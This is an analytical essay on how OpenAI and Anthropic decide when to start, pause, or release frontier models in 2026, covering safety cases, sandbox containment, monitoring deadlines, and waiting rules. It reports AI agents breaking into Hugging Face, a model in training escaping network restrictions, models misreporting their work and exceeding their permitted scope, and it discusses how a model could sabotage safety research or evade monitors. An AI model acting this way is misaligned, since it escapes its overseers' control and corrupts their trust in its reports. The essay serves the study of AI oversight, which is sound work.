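A model can do harm before it is finished. During pretraining it only predicts text, so the main danger is that somebody steals its weights. During RL it also writes and runs code, and it may reach computers its developer meant to keep it away from. OpenAI gave this as a reason for slowing its work in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's view that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally" grow.

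Tests of the finished model come too late to prevent either kind of harm. By then, the developer has also spent most of the money and has the strongest reason to carry on. Developers therefore have to use evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet, or is only partly trained, to decide whether to start or continue a training run.

### Evidence before the model exists

Smaller runs can provide some of that evidence. The developer trains small models with the planned data and methods, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extrapolates to the full run. If three trial models used 1%, 3% and 10% of the planned compute, they would add 14% to the total, and the developer would still have to extrapolate across a tenfold increase. A model's average error at predicting text usually falls smoothly enough for this to work, but particular abilities can appear more suddenly. In some models,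 the ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. Small models are also a poor guide to deception or sabotage, because they may not be capable enough to attempt either.

A checkpoint from the full run needs less extrapolation, but it exists only once the run has begun, so it can help the developer decide whether to continue but not whether to start. A pretraining checkpoint also hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools, so testers will underestimate it unless they first give it a short round of further training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out.

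Before the next training run starts, a developer can use the current model's results to forecast the next model's capabilities. OpenAI applies its strictest precautions both to models that have reached the Critical level and to models it forecasts will reach it. Forecasts of alignment are less reliable. For example, Anthropic's argument from prior models weakens with each large step in capability.

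A developer can also test the security of the training environment in advance. A secure environment protects people even if the successor behaves badly. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its training systems, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they all fail, the environment can probably hold today's models. The successor may be better at escaping, so OpenAI also recommends repeating the attacks with checkpoints from the training run itself, after a safety analysis.

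### Testing at set rises in compute

The earliest policies used compute to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", including during a training run. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods, so training with a method that is twice as efficient counts as using twice the compute. Anthropic also tested every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without a large training run.

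Under the policy, Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. This safety margin was larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue while the testers worked.

Suppose a developer uses the same chips and methods throughout a run, so that compute grows in proportion to time. One month into the run, the model only just avoids triggering the warning. The next test is due at four months, and the model would become dangerous at about six. The testers have two months to finish and stop the run if necessary. With a sixfold interval, the next test would be due at six months, leaving them no time.

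OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Testing at each doubling takes twice as many rounds as testing at each fourfold increase, but it makes an ability less likely to appear unnoticed between tests.

Both rules assumed that capability rises fairly steadily with compute, and RL made that assumption less useful. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Under its 2025 framework, the company relies on automated tests that it can repeat often, and checks them with slower expert studies. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk during development, it selects an appropriate checkpoint to assess.

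In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rise as one trigger for a full assessment and added a second trigger, six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Its current policy, from February 2026, is built around periodic Risk Reports. These can cover more kinds of evidence than a compute rule, but a compute rule lets staff calculate before a run exactly when they will have to test.

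### Preparing before the final run

A test during training is of little use if the developer hasn't decided how to respond to a bad result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing most of the risk work before the final training run, partly to reduce the burden on developers. A developer would first decide how much risk it could accept, then set thresholds in pairs, one for a dangerous ability and one for the protection that must be in place if the model reaches it. During the run, staff would compare their measurements with these thresholds.

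This shortens T in the waiting inequality, because the developer can do much of the preparation while still training or testing the previous model. It works less well when nobody knows which dangers to measure, as with the carmaker's air intake.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar structure for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level could make existing dangers worse, while one at the Critical level could create new ones and so needs safeguards during development as well.

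In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The Critical level for self-improvement bears most directly on how model generations overlap. One sign of it is an AI research scientist that is better than any human. Another is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. METR estimates a speed-up of about two at Anthropic, far below this fivefold threshold. The speed test would also give a late warning, because if each generation took four weeks, OpenAI would have built about three of them before it had three months of evidence.

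The framework doesn't specify the safeguards that a Critical model needs. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified strict enough standards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, and senior management can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Other work on the model continued. Later that month OpenAI was still planning the update while building the first model that might need it.

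A selective pause was probably better than a complete halt, since some of the work that continued could help make Astra safer. But the 2025 rule gave outsiders no way to tell whether the new requirements were strict enough.

### Safety cases for RL runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether an RL run may go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable.

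Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. For a training run, the developer has to show that the unfinished model won't cause serious harm while it trains, even though its behaviour will keep changing.

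OpenAI divides the technical part of the argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The most detailed account of the guidelines from outside OpenAI is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site.

Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave. Developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training tasks, especially those a model can pass by cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they would also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, and would stop further progress if the results crossed set thresholds. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well, making bad intentions harder for monitors to spot.

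Containment should limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Developers would strengthen the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model works, and the computers that host it. They would keep tamper-proof records of what the model does, so it couldn't hide evidence from later investigators.

Monitoring should let staff stop the model in time. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set period, the affected run should pause automatically.

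Several layers of safeguards can make serious harm much less likely, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of trying to escape, a 10% chance of getting out of the sandbox if it tries, and a 10% chance of avoiding the monitor. If the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1%. If the skill that gets the model out of the sandbox also lets it avoid the monitor, the chance is 1%. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how the layers perform together, as well as test results for each.

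Under the guidelines, someone from another team writes a dissent report on any gaps in the argument, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, safety leaders give advice that management can reject. To see what a veto adds, suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of recognising a bad safety case. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance of stopping it is 78%, compared with 35% if at least two have to agree. Individual vetoes also cause more unnecessary delay. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a good case 10% of the time, at least one will do so in 27% of good cases, and two or more in 3%. The real benefit is probably smaller than in this example,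 because the reviewers work for the same company and rely on the same evidence.

OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the developer should be ready to pause every affected run at once.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports another guideline, that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data or grades, and remove its effects if necessary. Good records would reduce rework by showing which work needs repair. But developers can't tell from records how far a student model has picked up a hidden preference, so they would still have to test the student or retrain it without the suspect data.

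The guidelines cover only RL training, so a developer can't use them to decide when to begin pretraining. For now, there is also no agreed standard of proof, so reviewers have to judge for themselves whether the arguments in the documents are strong enough to accept. OpenAI has begun to apply the guidelines internally, but it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify its practices.

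### A review before each stage

On 18 November OpenAI described a wider scheme that covers a model from training to release. Each model goes through three stages and needs a safety review to advance from one to the next.

| Stage | What happens | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for practical work | Alignment, controls on the surrounding system, and monitoring |
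| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use the model | Greater reliance on alignment and system controls |

OpenAI trains frontier models on a cluster with no live internet connection, limits their privileges inside a sandbox, and uses virtual machines to isolate the work further. During internal deployment, however, staff can give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. Strict containment would make the model much less useful at that stage, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour.

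OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. If staff decide to stop a research job, a central system called Control Room can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Control Room works through the shared computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each team building its own off switch.

At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but it gives no general pass mark. Responsibility is also vaguer than in the September guidelines. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but it doesn't make clear who must approve a model's move to the next stage or whether any one person can block it.

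The scheme orders only the stages of a single model, so OpenAI could train the next model while that one waited for its internal review. OpenAI also describes using models during the research stage, so a model could apparently do some work in a sandbox before it passed the review for internal deployment. If that work included writing training data or grading another model's answers, the review would come too late to stop the next model from inheriting a fault.

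Legal requirements, as OpenAI applies them, add little to the checks before and during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers models it has deployed externally and, for the risk that models evade oversight, some it uses internally. The reviews before a training run come mostly from policies that the company can change itself.

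### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026, but they stopped different kinds of work.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Start of its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
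| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause: its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

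OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and expand monitoring. It also held back its largest RL run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI first carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This was close to a gate, since the run had to wait for new evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

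The pause in RL training ended before all other work returned to normal. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say exactly when the slowdown started or when it expected to return to its usual pace.

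The company reported "significant costs and delays" to its frontier research but gave no total in dollars. It estimated that ongoing monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A research programme that spent $100 million running such models would therefore spend about $20 million more to monitor them.

The new monitoring rules also set deadlines for staff. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem. If the problem was a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams were expected to pause the work unless they could confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for a system that writes and runs code much faster than a person.

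The rules were soon tested on 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The monitoring met the deadline, but the containment had failed despite the repairs in August. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than earlier ones.

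OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause affected only internal research and development, so customers could keep using ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. IT之家, citing OpenAI's November account, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. It ended around 1 October if OpenAI counted from the day of the incident, or around 6 October if it counted from the announcement on 25 September. In either case, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases during the pause.

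OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run, even though the training already penalised that kind of escape. It planned a new run with more measures to improve alignment. Abandoning the run lost computing time, but a late repair might have left the model with whatever had led it to break the rules.

Anthropic also restricted some training that summer, after finding that its models had reached outside systems during security tests. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some RL environments and paused non-essential training.

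Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's September guidelines are more predictable than its August pause because they describe in advance what should stop a run. They do less to make pacing verifiable, since OpenAI chooses the reviewers and decides how much outsiders can see.

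### Anthropic delays pretraining

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training because it wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment. Amodei, the company's CEO, said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if needed.

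Security is a good reason to delay pretraining in particular. Once a run is under way, the developer has valuable weights to protect, and moving the work to safer computers could interrupt it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company is also replacing some outside software with its own, because a flaw in a supplier's code could give attackers a way in.

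The case for delaying pretraining to improve alignment depends on which faults the company hopes to prevent. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data, which it could not easily do after the run. Before adopting a major new training method, it also assesses whether the method is safe and whether staff will still be able to monitor models trained with it. It is improving its RL environments too, but it could have done that during pretraining.

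The extra time helps only if people use it for this work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, many from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These moves may also slow its capability research, so the delay could set the company back by more than the six weeks.

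Anthropic hasn't given a figure for the cost of the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. These delays include more than the late start of pretraining. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

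The dates in "at least six weeks, from November to January" are imprecise. They fit a delay from 20 November to 1 January, which is exactly six weeks, and one from 1 November to 31 January, which is 13 weeks.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. A company could exaggerate such a delay by claiming an earlier planned start date than the real one, or by relabelling a delay it needed for other reasons.

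Anthropic's share prospectus is some evidence that the company didn't invent the delay for the essay. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement and before the planned month had begun. In it, the company disclosed a delay of over a month and said the reason was to protect its weights better against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But outsiders can't use the prospectus to check the original date or the full length of the delay.

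Independent evaluators inside the company could check more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. His original proposal was to give them access like an employee's. Such evaluators could read old planning documents and computing schedules and confirm when the run starts. To judge whether Anthropic was ready to start it, they would also need to know what the security and alignment work was supposed to achieve. If Anthropic wrote those requirements down before January, the evaluators could compare the results with them. Otherwise they could confirm only that the company had waited.

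## Waiting before a new model helps build its successor

Anthropic never planned to sell Model 2, but its staff used the model heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l’uso ai soli processi interni* (2026), from the Italian news site Assodigitale, lists software engineering, generating data and managing long-running AI agents among the model's uses. A safety check required only at release would not have covered Model 2, even though later models may depend on its work.

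Models that do reach customers are also used inside the company first, for weeks or months according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that rules written for release may miss the risks of that period. A developer that wants evidence about a model before it can influence its successor therefore needs to check the model before using it in internal research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that developers test a model for scheming, and check that they can control it, before using it internally.

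### Anthropic's review before internal use

Section 2.18 of Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this review is much shorter than the one before a release, for practical reasons, and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. The summary doesn't give the review's length in days or identify anyone who can block internal deployment. Anthropic's general safety policy gives vetoes to the chief executive and the board, among others, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but that doesn't settle who could stop a model from starting internal work.

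The reviewers rely mostly or entirely on tests of older checkpoints, because the finished model is too new. They found no evidence that Model 2 was worse aligned than Mythos 5, Assodigitale reports. Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release the model. That is a reasonable basis for skipping tests of how customers might misuse a model, but not for skipping alignment tests, because a model that writes training data and runs agents inside the company has more influence on the next model than one that only answers customers' questions.

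As a further precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 in a few places with better controls. Such a pilot provides evidence from the finished model's real work, and thezvi thinks it is valuable if staff monitor it properly. He also suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, which may be the most dangerous stage, though he accepts that fresher evidence would be expensive. His argument is strongest for models like Model 2, which never undergo the longer review.

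### The 14-day rule and the proposed law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

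Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan. The proposal is one of five principles for legislation in Amodei's essay. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches points out that the essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee for the proposal.

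Amodei argues that a wait would keep the cycle of models improving models from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. He makes a weaker claim for the 14-day wait, saying only that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

Neither reason explains why the law should require 60 days rather than 30 or 180, but some arithmetic helps. If every model has to wait before it helps build the next, the chain of models can't grow by more than one per waiting period, however good at research they become. The table compares this limit with the 69 days between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

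| Wait | Share of the 69 days | Most steps in the chain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 20% | 26 |
| 60 days | 87% | 6 |
| 90 days | 130% | 4 |

At 69 days per model, Anthropic would produce about five Fable models a year. A 14-day wait would still allow new models to arrive about five times as fast, so it would matter mainly if development sped up enormously. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the pace near or below its current level.

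Training dates matter more here than release dates, which are only a proxy for them. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training about 38 days apart, counting from the middle of each reported period, so a 14-day wait would be about 37% of the interval and a 60-day wait about 158%. Under a 60-day rule, Model 2 could not have helped with Model 3, and could have helped with Model 4 only in the last two weeks or so. Under a 90-day rule, it could not have helped with either. These rules would have given people two and three months, respectively, of evidence from other uses of Model 2 before any successor relied on its research.

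### How much a wait slows development

Research can continue during the wait because the developer can still use the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research for one generation takes 70 days with the new model and 140 with the old one. During a 14-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in seven days, so the research takes 77 days instead of 70. In general, if research goes k times as fast with the new model, each day of waiting adds 1 − 1/k days, until the old model has finished the research by itself.

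| Research speed with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old | 70 | 73 | 82 | 88 |
| 2 times the old | 70 | 77 | 100 | 115 |
| 5 times the old | 70 | 81 | 118 | 142 |

The figures are in days per generation. They exclude the training run, which a better research model shortens less, so real delays would be the same or smaller.

The wait causes little delay when the new model is only slightly better and much more when it is a large step forward. This is useful in a rule meant to slow self-improvement, but it also means that a developer has the most to gain from breaking the rule when the new model is most powerful. Anthropic is probably near the top row, where the 14-day rule delays each generation by about three days. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, but that estimate compares the past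 year with earlier years, and the gain from any single new model should be smaller.

This changes the waiting inequality, in which a week's delay cost the company $20 million. In the top row, a 14-day wait delays the successor by 2.8 days and costs $8 million. If there is a 10% chance of a serious fault that would add $400 million in rework, the wait pays for itself when two weeks of tests have at least a 20% chance of finding the fault. A 60-day wait costs about $34 million, so the tests would need an 86% chance of finding it. A company that counted only its own costs might well adopt the short wait voluntarily and reject the long one. If $3 billion of possible harm to others is also counted, the 60-day wait is worthwhile when the tests have about a 10% chance of finding the fault, which is the economic case for requiring that wait by law.

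### What testers can find in two weeks

Two weeks is long enough to repeat automated tests on the finished model. Repeating them would by itself improve on a review based on older checkpoints, and might catch a fault that appeared late in training.

Evidence from real use takes longer. Anthropic has other AI models scan a large part of its internal use and pass on the most worrying cases, but thezvi reports that researchers read only about 50 of these a week, or 100 during the wait. A second automated stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the reported tests it also threw out most of the genuine problems.

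Anthropic has also taken much longer than two weeks to notice some simple failures. In one evaluation its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they broke into real websites. The company found this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters and logging for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. These were faults in safeguards rather than in a model's character, and a hidden tendency to sabotage research would be harder to spot.

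A wait also prevents staff from collecting some of the evidence it is meant to provide. If they can't use the model for capability research, they can't observe how it behaves there, so it begins that work on the fifteenth day with no record. Anthropic could address this by starting a pilot when the wait ends, as it did with Model 2, and giving the model only tasks whose results a person or program can check.

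A longer wait would give outsiders time to take part in the testing. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so work on that scale would fit into a 90-day wait but not one of 14 or 60 days. The study is only a rough guide because it measured the pace of research rather than the safety of one model. Two weeks of well-planned tests would still be more useful than 90 days of waiting without any.

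### Where safety work ends

The exemption for safety work is sensible because it gives safety researchers the best model two weeks before anyone else. Without it, they would have to study a new model using weaker AI assistants, and the wait would not slow capability research relative to safety research.

Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work because many projects serve both purposes. A tool that finds training tasks a model can pass by cheating will make the next model more honest, and probably more capable. Faster code for running experiments helps both safety and capabilities researchers. Training models on human ratings began largely as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which category a project belongs in. Amodei says in his essay that an evaluator could judge this. That would help with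 disputed cases, but a developer starts far too many jobs for an outsider to rule on each one.

The exemption also creates a risk of sabotage, separate from the risk of cheating. Under the 14-day rule, a misaligned model inclined to sabotage safety research could start working on that research the day its training ended. It might even write the tests that its successor has to pass.

The two reasons for waiting conflict over safety work. Someone who mainly wants to slow self-improvement should exempt it from the wait, while someone who mainly wants to stop faults from spreading should be most careful with it. A narrower exemption would partly satisfy both. For example, the new model could search for security flaws during the wait, because engineers can confirm each flaw it reports. Writing tests for its successor, or grading the results, could wait until people know more about the new model.

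### Large steps and small ones

The rule covers models that advance the frontier, and whether a model does so depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers once solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench is more relevant to a rule about research, but a developer that wanted to avoid the wait would prefer the index.

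A numerical threshold would also let a developer split one large step into several small ones. If a law covered only models at least three points above the one before, a developer could train two models, each 1.5 points better than the last, and neither would have to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a full wait would fix this, because the second model would then be three points ahead and have to wait.

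A longer wait makes splitting a step more tempting. In the invented example, avoiding a 14-day wait saves three to 11 days per generation, which may not be worth the trouble, but avoiding a 90-day wait saves up to 72 days.

Requiring a wait for every new model, however small the improvement, would close the gap. But if the law demanded a full evaluation during each wait, developers would have a reason to save up improvements and train fewer, larger models. Results from earlier models would then be less informative about each new one.

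Besides splitting, a developer could get around the rule by further training the new model's weights, which a ban on using the model for research does not clearly prohibit. The next model would then inherit the new model's faults directly, even if the new model had done no research.

### Internal use with no clear first day

Anthropic counts the 14 days from the end of training, so it doesn't have to identify the first day of internal use. But the end of training can be just as hard to identify. If the 14 days for Model 3 had started only when the released version was ready, staff could already have been doing research with the early version, which METR found stronger at that work. They could also use a checkpoint while training continued.

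Internal use of a new model tends to spread gradually, so the effect of a waiting period depends on when it starts. Suppose a developer gives the model to 5% of its researchers and doubles the number every week. A 14-day wait that began with the first users would end when only 20% of researchers had the model. If the wait instead began when half of them had it, it would start about nine days after the first wait would have ended, and the model would already have had much of its influence on its successor.

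A similar dispute arose over Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks if it released a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The company gave the model first to its own staff and then to a small outside group, so when the duty began depended on which step counted as a release. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that launch partners had access well before the announcement on 7 April, so the duty began earlier than Anthropic had assumed.

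Anthropic already distinguishes between limited and full internal deployment, and The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Such a delay is a useful restraint, but a limited deployment can grow, as low-rate production of the F-35 did, unless the developer caps it in advance.

A better rule would apply to individual jobs. The waiting period could start with the first checkpoint that beats the previous model at research tasks. Until the period ended, the company's servers would refuse any request from a capability project to use the new model or its later versions. A large further round of training would restart the period. The number of people with access for other purposes would then not matter.

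Enforcing the rule in software would also answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint that the essay doesn't say who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. The blogger compares Anthropic's rule to written instructions for a coding agent. In his own work, such an agent twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. OpenAI's Control Room, which can cut off a model from one central point, suggests such controls are feasible.

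Somebody outside the company would still need to see the log. Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates, but thezvi says that developers have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Some people expect staff to check informally. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Jacob Young argued that an employee would expose the pretraining delay if it were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible for a six-week delay that hundreds of people would know about, but an engineer who lets a new model fix one training script on the ninth day may not realise that this is a breach.

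## Holding back a release

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has paid for the training, and staff have often used the model for weeks. Releasing it gives access to customers whose mistakes and intentions the developer can't control, so most test results are due before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many test results, covering jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, invented facts, health advice, dangerous capabilities and how well people can monitor the model. The alignment chapter alone covers whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its coding work or contacts other agents without permission, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also ran alignment tests. Company leaders then decide whether to release the model, and outside testers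 have no vote.

The leaders can release the model to everyone, release it to selected users, train it further or abandon it. The best choice depends largely on what the problem is. Filters or limiting access to carefully chosen users can keep attackers from using a dangerous ability, but neither helps much if the model deceives the people it works for. In that case, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

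### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. thezvi quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

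GPT-6 Astra set a high standard for staying within limits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no comparable score, so it is hard to tell how far that model fell short of the standard.

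In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain says the new model had improved on "laziness", but she describes a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. If a developer rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks, the model may learn to ignore limits that stand in the way. A test that only counted finished tasks could then score this fault as an improvement.

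OpenAI gave up less by cancelling than it would have with the first model of a new generation, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. Being routine doesn't make the decision less useful as a precaution, because a company that treats poor alignment results as an ordinary reason to drop a product will probably act on them more often than one that waits for an emergency.

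The cancellation covered only one model of the 6.1 generation. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, and GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and anything blocking its work. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were regressions from GPT-6 Astra, so a comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra can't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra has a milder form of them.

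OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). For customers, the cancellation meant a delay of at most about seven weeks. The delay did not fully solve the honesty problem. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

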